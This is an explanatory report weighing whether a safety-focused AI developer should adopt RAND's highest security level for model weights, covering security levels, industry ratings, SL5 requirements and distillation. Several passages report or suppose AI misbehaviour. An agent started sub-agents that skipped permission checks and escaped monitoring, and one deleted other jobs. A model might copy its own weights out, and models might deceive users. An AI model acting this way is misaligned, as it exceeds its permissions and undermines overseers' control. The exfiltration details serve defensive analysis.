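# Should a safety-focused AI developer adopt the highest level of security alone?

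## What is the highest security level, and how far from it are the leading developers?

A large AI model consists mostly of a very big file of numbers called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well, and nearly everything the model can do afterwards depends on their final values. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are among the few frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Some people at these companies think AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. A developer that takes this risk seriously has a reason to keep everyone else, including the most capable intelligence services, from obtaining its model weights. But security that strong would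 be expensive and would probably slow the developer's research, which might let a less careful rival overtake it. People who work on AI risk disagree about whether such a developer should adopt this level of security alone.

### What a thief gets

Ordinary customers never hold the weights. They send every request to the developer's computers through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore screen requests, refuse some, close accounts and withdraw the model. People sometimes get around these controls, but the developer can usually respond when it notices.

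Anthropic had to respond in this way in April 2026. Contractors at firms that label data for the company exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a model. The key gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which reviews the security content of the company's disclosures, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights. If they had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access.

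A thief also has a financial advantage, because they pay to run a model but not to train it. RAND, a US nonprofit research organization with long ties to national security work, set out the costs in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). At that price, $78 million would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old and both models are long outdated, but a thief would still avoid the cost of training.

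To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, enough computing power, and the architecture, which is the structure of the network that the weights fit into. RAND thought a thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. The thief can then use the model without monitoring or limits and train it further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

RAND's second reason for concentrating on weights was that they are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, and it is simple enough for one of them to memorize. Much of the training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model, by contrast, already ran to terabytes in 2024, and few of the staff who use them need to read the whole file. A developer can let staff work with a model through interfaces that resist copying and can watch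 for very large transfers.

### RAND's five levels

The RAND team interviewed 32 people for the report. Six were government specialists in information security and fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies; the rest came from the security industry, independent AI research and the study of insider threats. The team used the interviews and the published literature to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of gaining access to the weights. Some are common in corporate break-ins, such as exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password. Others involve bribing or blackmailing an employee, tampering with equipment before it reaches the developer, or getting physical access to the machines.

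The team listed a vector if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack on a digital system. They also included vectors that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and asked the experts how feasible each attack vector would be for each class. Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is based on one of these classes, and a developer at that level should probably be able to stop attackers of that class.

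| Level | Whom it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
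| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL4 and SL5 both involve attacks by states, and they differ in how badly the state wants the model. An SL4 attacker is a capable agency doing its routine work, with perhaps a hundred people on the job. An SL5 attacker is one of the world's best agencies treating this one theft as a top priority, with a hundred times the money and with tools that outsiders may not know exist. No company can yet reach SL5.

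Attackers' budgets give some sense of the distance between security levels. An attacker at the top of the SL5 class can spend a thousand times as much as one at the top of the SL3 class. RAND's scale doesn't measure the cost of defense, which may not rise by the same factor.

The levels are also less exact than their numbering suggests. RAND described its attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, and the feasibility scores are rounded averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. A developer can be at SL4 against remote hacking and SL2 against a bribed technician. Since an attacker needs only one route that works, the weakest defense matters more than the average. Calling a developer "just below SL3" is therefore a judgment about where its worst gaps lie, and two competent reviewers could disagree about it.

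### Two different opponents

Suppose a careful developer has the best model in the world and a lead of three months over its closest rival. The rival is less careful. It tests its models less and would release a dangerous one sooner. Meanwhile an intelligence service in a hostile state would like a copy of either company's model. (The three months are invented for the example.)

The rival is building its own model and will catch up without stealing anything if the careful developer loses enough time. If the careful developer starts the year three months ahead and stricter security sets it back by four months, a rival that keeps its pace will end the year a month ahead. Better data center security does nothing to prevent the rival from catching up this way, and may be the reason it does.

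The state, by contrast, may be far behind in its own research, and stealing a model's weights would let it catch up without doing that research itself. It can choose its target based on how well each company guards its weights. If the careful developer moves to SL5 and the rival stays at SL3, the state can still try to steal the rival's model, which is three months older.

In practice, the threats from states and rival companies overlap a little. A rival can also spy, but SL3 should already stop industrial espionage, so this gives a developer little reason to go higher. A state can also create a new competitor by giving stolen weights to its own companies, but preventing that still means preventing the theft. With those qualifications, the reason to go beyond SL3 is to stop theft by states, and the reason to hesitate is that slowing down could help a rival. An argument for more security is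 therefore incomplete if it considers only the danger from states, as is an argument that a slowdown would be disastrous if it considers only the recklessness of the rival.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. That level is enough to keep out criminal groups without state backing, but not to reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

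Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House on the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, went further, saying on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports the same remark and much the same rating. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security does not match the risks they describe.

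The newspaper cited unnamed people for the rating, and Reuters could not confirm the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and objected that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

That is a reasonable complaint about precision. An outside reviewer cannot see most of a company's defenses and may rate it too low. But the reviewer can also miss holes that an insider would find, and so rate it too high. Lack of access makes the rating less certain, and it's hard to say whether the rating would be too high or too low.

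In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic described its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. The company wrote that these protections should secure model weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The program's scope excludes sophisticated insiders and states with capabilities such as "novel zero-day attack chains". A zero-day is a software flaw that the defenders don't yet know about, and a chain uses several flaws in a row to get from an outer system to an inner one. Anthropic acknowledged that stopping such attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

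The February report lists ten substantial controls. A second employee must approve any request for access to weights. Employees' devices run only software the company has approved. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects stolen credentials used from an unapproved location, even if they are valid.

Another control limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because the weights are so large. At ten gigabits per second, a two-terabyte file could be copied out in under half an hour. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at ten megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than 18 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. These speeds are illustrative, as Anthropic does not give its own. Such a cap is a serious obstacle for a criminal group, but a more patient state attacker might wait or find another route, such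 as a person with physical access to the machines.

Anthropic's program leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, which bears directly on the disputed rating. The company defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so it includes an ordinary engineer with the right permissions. RAND, however, puts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. RAND's categories and Anthropic's don't match exactly, and some of Anthropic's controls do work against insiders, especially the second approval. Even so, Anthropic's own description supports the outside reviewers, and the program probably falls somewhat short of a full SL3, as Rosen said.

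Anthropic's position had not changed by the summer, although its models had advanced. Its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August 14, covers events up to mid-July. According to Faisal, the report again puts sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day chains out of scope for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. It adds that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets that bar, and that Anthropic is investing heavily to get there. Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors' systems, just as RAND could not inspect Anthropic's, so its claim about other companies is an informed opinion. Its claim about itself is an admission against interest and deserves more weight than a rating from unnamed people.

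The same report disclosed a model, called Model 2, that Anthropic keeps for internal work and outsiders cannot use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws attention to a test of how far a model can substitute for the company's own researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5, the most capable model that Anthropic had offered to outside customers at the time. Mowshowitz thinks that the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and that ASL-3 precautions are inadequate for it. Any developer's strongest model may be one that it has decided not to sell, and then outsiders can get it only by stealing it. A thief who wants to build AI, and not just use it, would also value a model that is good at research.

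The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives three reasons why the company expects the problem to get harder. First, new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose own security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. Second, AI is improving attackers' capabilities faster than defenses are maturing. Third, as Anthropic checks its customers more closely and makes it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers, the legitimate and semi-legitimate routes to those abilities become harder to use, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive. If this is right, a developer that only maintains its present defenses will fall to a lower level on RAND's scale.

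Much less is public about OpenAI's security. The evidence that it is at or below SL3 comes from the *Financial Times*'s sources, Rosen, and Anthropic's general remark about the industry. Neither the newspaper's ratings nor Rosen's comment covers other frontier developers, such as Google.

### Break-ins, leaks and known thefts

The security firm Hacktron broke into OpenAI in 2026. A private firm has far fewer resources than a state, so the break-in is mainly evidence about the lower half of RAND's scale. It also does not show that OpenAI would have failed to stop a theft of its model weights, since the intruder would still have had to reach the machines that hold them, read the files and move terabytes of data out without setting off an alarm. But it does make it hard to believe that the company's outer defenses would hold against an attacker with a hundred times the staff.

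RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a model approaching GPT-4's performance. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders and someone passed them on, so nobody had to break in.

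As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed that an attacker had broken into a frontier developer and stolen its weights, and that still appears to be true a year later. The contractors who misused Anthropic's key in April 2026 got no weights, and the December coverage of the *Financial Times* report describes exposure to theft but no completed theft.

This record is perhaps somewhat reassuring about criminals, who would probably try to sell what they stole or demand a ransom, which would reveal the theft. It is much weaker evidence about states. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and an intelligence service that has obtained a frontier model gains nothing by announcing it. A developer that found out might not announce it either.

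It might also not find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, Anthropic ran contractors' conversations with its models without the filters that should block help with biological weapons. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the logging of their warnings. This failure did not involve model weights, but it happened at a company that was trying hard to watch for such failures.

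A more relevant incident occurred on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, where an Anthropic employee had given an AI agent an open-ended task. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and the company's automated monitoring did not cover any of them. Anthropic discovered them only because one of them deleted many other jobs on the cluster, apparently by mistake. Someone quietly copying files might not have alerted the company in this way.

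## What would the highest level require, and how much would it slow a developer?

At SL5, the machines that hold the weights sit on a network with no link to the internet, and the cables leading out of them are too slow to carry a whole model in any useful time. These measures can stop a thief the developer hasn't noticed.

In RAND's 2024 report, SL5 includes every measure from the four lower levels and adds more. The most detailed plan since then is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force is a nonprofit project that draws on engineers from AI companies, data center operators and government security specialists. The plan is a first draft and covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief contributed to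 it, but that doesn't mean either company has agreed to follow it.

The strictest rules in the draft apply only to models the developer decides need SL5 protection. Staff could work on less capable models under lighter rules, so the disruption depends partly on how much of the research requires the most capable models.

### Isolated networks

Thiergart and colleagues describe a network where staff would do most of their research. It can span several buildings but has no connection to any outside network. Inside it are smaller networks called "weight enclaves", each in a single building. An enclave holds the protected models and every system that must read their weights directly, including those used for training, running and fine-tuning the models and for interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a model do.

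This arrangement defends against remote hacking and hampers an insider, or a misbehaving AI model, that tries to send the weights out. The last line of defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave. The draft leaves the exact limit to each developer, but RAND suggested that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave an isolated network by all routes combined. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to leak.

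But a thief may not need the whole file. Models can still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits, and part of a large model might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its size in memory. On that assumption, the same leak would take four months. If dangerous models become much smaller, this kind of limit may stop working.

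Researchers often work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result, changing a line and trying again, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon. The draft prohibits this kind of interactive coding inside enclaves. All code that runs there must first pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, so an interpretability researcher would have to plan an experiment, submit the code and wait.

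The researcher would also have trouble getting the results out, because a recording of a model's internal activity can be very large. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need. For example, they suggest removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. This saves bandwidth, but people outside the enclave could no longer check the reasoning for signs of trouble.

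The draft is more permissive outside the enclaves, where staff and AI systems could run unreviewed code on confined machines with few privileges. A protected model could propose experiments for those machines to run.

Training across several data centers is harder. The draft does not allow a network connection between enclaves in different buildings, so any large transfer has to be made on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make multi-site training infeasible. They offer one speculative workaround, in which the sites train separately and exchange updates by disk once a day.

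Customers would also lose access to the model, because a network with no outside connections cannot answer requests from an app. Thiergart asked in *Security* (2025), a conference talk, whether a developer could keep running models for users at SL5 at all. The draft mostly avoids this problem because its main use case is a company close to automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. Such a company might gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that still depends on selling access to its newest model would lose much of its income.

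### Hardware that holds the weights

For models that serve customers, RAND proposed a different approach, a device similar to a hardware security module. Organizations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most sensitive keys in these sealed modules, which can use a key without revealing it. RAND's device would store the weights, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for outputting the weights. Even an administrator with full control of the surrounding computers could not copy the model, and a tamperproof case would protect it from someone who opened the machine.

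Researchers would have less freedom to experiment with a model in such a device. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a score calculated by a formula called the loss function. Researchers like to try new loss functions, but an engineer who can choose any formula can pick ones whose results reveal the weights, so the device's hardware would have to restrict the choice. Popular software for debugging and interpretability also gives the user full access to the weights, and RAND thinks it falls short of even SL3.

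In 2024 RAND knew of no existing device of this kind. No one had settled how many such devices could share weights during training, or how to stop weights from leaking through a model's answers. Developers apparently still lack such a device. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers about what the field should do next. Developing a tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of a chip, ranked fourth.

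Some chips already offer confidential computing, but Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in them. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a protected area in the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. SL5 would require the AI chip to do both itself, so that an attacker who took over the rest of the computer would gain nothing. Manufacturers also don't promise protection against physical attacks.

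Another gap is that an attacker might combine permitted operations, each harmless alone, into a sequence that carries data out. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, checks the order of the steps as well as each step. Developers could also group operations into bundles and verify each bundle. They would not have to wait for chipmakers, but their software would become more complicated. Engineers who write new low-level routines to make models run faster would need approval for each one before trying it on a protected model.

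### Suppliers of software, chips and data

A state can attack a developer through its suppliers, by tampering with a chip at the factory or hiding malicious code in a widely used program. At SL5, RAND would have developers write all their software themselves or get it from an extremely reliable source. Any outside hardware would have to come from suppliers recommended by well-informed bodies, such as national security agencies.

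AI researchers build on large amounts of other people's software and are used to installing new tools whenever they need them. According to RAND, popular machine learning platforms depend on so many other programs that they would probably fail even the review for SL4. A developer would need to put in a very large effort to secure them or build replacements. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, later wrote *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to propose a US government program. The essay notes that leading AI companies' codebases can run to billions of lines.

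For hardware, Thiergart and colleagues mostly apply existing US government guidance. Developers would keep an inventory of suppliers, extend their security rules to subcontractors, and inspect components with methods such as X-rays.

The paper's rules for incoming data depart further from current practice. Training data, prompts and code from outside would all stay in an isolated area until the developer had screened them, because they can contain hidden attacks that change how a model behaves. The screening is aimed at sabotage more than theft. It would delay any project that needs fresh outside data and give only partial protection, since the paper concedes that the best available screening does not stop sophisticated attackers.

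### People and buildings

A state that cannot hack its way in may bribe an employee, threaten one or get its own candidate hired. The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. Everyone fills in a long questionnaire based on the US government's form for security clearances, and for the top two tiers the developer also interviews the employee and people who know them. The developer screens staff again every 18 months in the lowest tier and every 13 months in the highest. People in the upper tiers must report foreign contacts and travel and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the top tier also accept restrictions after they leave.

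At least two people from the top tier must be present at all times in any room that connects to the SL5 network, and anyone outside that tier needs a constant escort from it. Every computer on the network has to be in such a room, so a developer that followed this literally would have to put most of its researchers through the strictest vetting or have someone accompany them all day.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers cut authorized access to perhaps a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

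The buildings would follow the rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle highly classified material. These rooms normally have no windows, and their walls muffle speech. They also have radio shielding, because computers give off faint signals that a nearby spy can extract information from. Extra shielding around the machines in the enclaves would weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. RAND would also add armed guards and frequent inspections, for example weekly, of every device for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables.

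Staff could not bring in phones or wireless equipment, and the rooms would have no cameras or microphones. That rules out video calls and working from home on anything that needs the network. Thiergart and colleagues would allow an office in San Francisco to connect to a distant data center through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, but they are unsure whether the connection could withstand a top intelligence service. If it couldn't, the engineers might have to work at the data center, and Thiergart thinks it would be extremely hard to persuade them to move to the desert.

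### Why RAND called it "currently not possible"

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all the measures would probably require help from the national security community. The main obstacle was protecting a model while people use it. A developer that only wants to store a model securely can draw on long experience with classified networks, but a model that serves customers needs some connection to the internet. RAND did not believe that standard products and practices could defend a connected system against a determined, capable state, and the special hardware meant to solve this problem did not exist.

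National security agencies matter because they have resources a private company cannot simply buy. They may know which suppliers a foreign intelligence service has compromised, and they can check job applicants against secret records. The US government also reserves its highest grade of network encryption devices for itself and its contractors, and a company without a government contract cannot use the government's program of trusted chip factories. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but they leave open whether it is good enough.

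Since 2024, the Task Force has turned part of SL5 into written requirements, and commercial chips have gained some of the necessary features. Nevo wrote that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against top-priority state operations, and proposed starting with small government pilot sites that would run models but not train them from scratch. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists working prototypes among the project's planned products. None of this is a working SL5 system, so RAND's statement still holds.

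Even a finished SL5 system might not stop the most capable states. The experts RAND interviewed ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that nothing would seriously hinder those states. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system stops most of their operations.

### Money, preparation and speed

SL5 would burden a developer in three ways that people sometimes conflate. The developer would need money to build and staff the system, and years to get it ready. After that, its researchers would work more slowly for as long as the rules applied.

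Nevo gives a rough estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale, government-owned SL5 data centers, without a breakdown. A large part would presumably pay for things that any frontier data center needs, such as chips and power, so the extra cost of security should be lower. There would also be running costs. Even at SL4, RAND expects security to require a team of about 100 people and a significant share of the company's annual budget.

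Estimates of preparation time range from about two to five years. RAND said only that some of the work might take years, based on its interviews. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives five years of research and development, which is a judgment about unsolved engineering problems. The figure of two to three years is the planned length of Nevo's proposed government program, and it assumes that many agencies cooperate.

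In May 2025, Thiergart said the Task Force aimed to make SL5 available to US developers within three years. The draft standard now gives 2028 or 2029, after which a developer should be able to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. The Task Force had held workshops with engineers for about nine months by then, so it had a reasonable view of the work involved. But the date also reflects when the protection might be needed. The draft cites OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

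The date is a target, and the project does not expect developers to meet it without a special effort. The Institute for Security and Technology says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come too late for the start of automated AI research. Chips could be the tightest constraint, because their security features take years to develop and have to be in the design before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues list the availability of suitable chips as an open question. The six-month switch is also untested.

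There is even less evidence about how much research would slow. RAND wrote that SL4 would already demand much larger sacrifices in productivity than the levels below it, but its experts differed widely about how much the strictest measures would hinder work. Some said that limiting the flow of data out of sensitive systems would barely affect legitimate work, and others said it would do severe harm. Thiergart warned that copying the way US agencies divide up information would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". That is an informed opinion about a stricter system than the one in the Task Force's later draft, which was designed partly to avoid such losses.

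None of these sources measured the slowdown, so the central number in the debate is a guess. A developer could measure it by having one team follow the draft's rules for a few months and comparing its progress with a similar team's, but no such result is public.

The slowdown depends heavily on how much of a developer's research needs direct access to the weights of its best model. Suppose a fifth does, and the new rules make that part take three times as long and everything else 10 percent longer. A year's work then takes almost 18 months, so the developer loses about a third of its speed. If only a twentieth of the research needs direct access, the loss is about a sixth. All these inputs are invented, but a developer could probably find out from its own records how much of its research needs direct access.

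The slowdown would also depend on the type of work. A long training run can continue for weeks without anyone changing the code, so the wait for approval matters little. Debugging and interpretability work would suffer more because they depend on many quick attempts. Slower interpretability work is a problem for a safety-focused developer because it is one of the ways the developer hopes to find out whether a model is dangerous.

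### Could AI do the security work?

AI systems could probably reduce some of these burdens, especially for software. They can review code before a person signs it, which would shorten the wait for each experiment. They can also search for flaws in the programs a developer relies on and rewrite the unsafe parts. In the same talk in May 2025, Thiergart mentioned that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, and later models are much better at this. Gekker and colleagues include AI that writes more secure code among their top ten priorities. If this goes well, replacing insecure machine learning software could become a manageable project within a few years.

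Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may design code specifically to fool AI reviewers. A developer that worries about its own models turning against it also has a reason not to let one of them approve code for the enclave. It could have several different models check each other, or have people examine a sample, but either would use up some of the time that AI review saves.

Automated research could increase or reduce the slowdown. An AI researcher can work inside the enclave all day without discomfort, so many of the rules that burden human staff would matter less. But AI systems that produce experiments very quickly would spend more of their time waiting if a person still had to approve each one. Measurements of the slowdown for today's human teams might therefore soon be out of date.

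Physical work would be harder to speed up. AI may help engineers design a secure chip, but a factory still has to make it, and a developer that buys its chips must first persuade the supplier to change the design. Shielded buildings need construction crews and inspections.

Vetting depends on interviews, other people's willingness to talk, and the law. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or how far a company may monitor its employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois. An AI system could read an applicant's file in seconds, but a private company would still lack access to the government records that might reveal a spy.

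## What would stronger security protect, and what would still leak?

A developer that pays for SL5 hopes above all to keep its lead. SL5 for model weights guards against the theft of a finished model, but it does much less to stop rivals from catching up by training on the model's answers, learning the developer's methods or doing their own research.

### How theft destroys a lead

Suppose a developer is eight months ahead of the companies in a hostile state, and its tests suggest that its newest model sometimes deceives its users. The developer could spend five months looking for the cause and still be three months ahead. If the state steals the weights before then, its companies have the same model and can start building on it the next day. Every month the developer then spends on safety work may put it a month behind.

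Zach Stein-Perlman argues on the blog AI Lab Watch that SL3 or SL4 is very inadequate for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, because if a thief can take such a model immediately, the developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the geopolitical situation would also be worse than if the US had a solid lead.

The argument holds only if the developer would use its lead for safety. The developer might instead spend the extra months building an even more capable model. If a domestic rival is two months behind, the developer can pause for two months at most before losing first place, however well it guards its weights.

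Theft does more damage once AI does much of the research. Stein-Perlman considers AI that helps a company as much as making all its employees ten times faster, and estimates in a footnote that such AI would speed up overall progress only about threefold. The speedup is smaller than tenfold because AI progress depends more on computing power than on labor. Researchers who think and write code ten times faster still have to wait while chips run their experiments. The estimate is one person's judgment, without a published calculation, so the true figure could be well above or below three.

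If it is right, a developer that has such a model to itself makes a year of ordinary progress in four months, while a rival without one makes only four months of progress, so the lead grows quickly. A thief who copies the model on its first day removes the existing lead and may gain a similar speedup, in which case the lead doesn't grow back.

AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, though probably by less than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after an 11-week investigation. As Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9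 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the central figure.

US developers often say they need a lead to stay ahead of China. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that if China can steal whatever they build, they are racing on its behalf. If a superhuman AI researcher were stolen, Harjas writes, the developers would have "no lead to burn on safety and alignment". Harjas concludes that the US should not let its developers push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states.

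This conclusion depends on the claims that a state could easily steal the model and that it could then use the model effectively. Harjas supports the first claim with break-ins by security startups, including Hacktron's at OpenAI, but the reports that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 are better evidence. The second claim is less certain because it depends on what else the state has.

Some benefits of strong security don't depend on having a lead. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* lists several reasons for theft, including to train away a model's safeguards and use it for mass surveillance or weapons development. A state could do that even if it were far behind in the AI race. Banerjee also includes the possibility that the model itself is the thief and copies its weights to computers its developer doesn't monitor.

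### What a thief still needs

After stealing a model, a thief mainly needs chips. Running one copy takes little computing power, but automated research would take a great many copies at once, plus chips for the experiments they propose and for training the next model. For this reason, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that developers behind the frontier could not start a cycle of self-improvement with a model's weights alone. danielms works at a company that serves open-weight models, which anyone can download, and so has an interest in playing down their danger. Still, Stein-Perlman's threefold estimate rests on the same point about computing power.

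The threefold speedup would also multiply the thief's pace. Suppose a chip shortage limits a state's companies to half the speed of the developer they steal from. With the stolen model, they would move at one and a half times the developer's old speed, while the developer, using the same model, would move at three times. The lead would fall to zero on the day of the theft and then start to grow again, unless the state could keep stealing each new model. In practice the thief might do worse, since running copies of the model would take scarce chips away from experiments.

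A thief may also struggle to build a successor because the weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. However, Banerjee mentions that if the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might be able to get some of the company's methods by asking the model about them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights would probably have stolen many of the methods too.

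For these reasons, Banerjee thinks a stolen copy of a public model may be worth little, particularly if free models are only a few months behind. An unreleased model that made research five times faster would be worth more, because a country that was behind could use it internally and perhaps overtake the developer it stole from.

Most of these writers worry about China, whose position on chips is mixed. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a US congressional commission in April 2026 that Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted AI chips (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). But the government seems to prefer building up domestic chipmakers, even if that means near-term shortages. The US loosened its export controls in late 2025, but by the time of Lohn's testimony China had not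 bought any of the chips this made available.

Lohn also doubts that China is pursuing the same goals in AI as the US. Its companies have concentrated on cheap models that many people can use, and its government worries that foreign models may carry their makers' views or hidden triggers. Until recently, this gave China limited reason to steal a frontier model. Lohn thinks China now has more reason to do so, because the best models can find software flaws that are useful in attacks. Anthropic had also restricted access to Claude Mythos, so China would have to steal the model to learn what it could do.

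A thief might not need the model itself to exploit the software flaws it can find. AI companies hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws that their models have found, and Lohn considers these lists an enticing target. A state could use such a list with hardly any chips, and the list is so small that a limit on outgoing data would not stop its theft.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without breaking in. In distillation, the rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it becomes a security problem when a rival does it against the developer's wishes.

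In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. According to their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

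US developers try to block customers in China, but the companies got around this by sending requests through cloud providers and through resellers that automatically hide who the user is. They also used gray-market intermediaries known as "transfer stations". To save money, they bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Their software switched to another route when a US company blocked one.

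NSA, CISA and FBI say distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy and has significantly cut the time and money needed to train a frontier model. The agencies give no figure for the time saved. They also attribute some of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 training data to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the first versions of R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates, but their advisory is not precise enough to show how much distillation contributed to each model.

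The companies also needed a capable model to train, chips to train it on, and engineers who knew how to use the data. A RAND study of July 2026 attributes DeepSeek's success to its own technical advances as well as distillation. Distillation may still be central, as the agencies claim, but a company with few chips or poor engineers could not have produced these models by collecting answers.

SL5 would stop distillation of a model that only the developer's staff can use, because outsiders could not send it questions. Any model that serves the public would remain exposed, even if no one could steal its weights. To defend against distillation, the agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious patterns of use, share information about them with other companies, and subtly alter the answers that suspected copiers receive. Altering answers could harm legitimate customers if a developer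 mistook them for copiers.

Making distillation harder makes weight theft more attractive, and a state that cannot steal the weights has more reason to help its companies distill the model by collecting its answers.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

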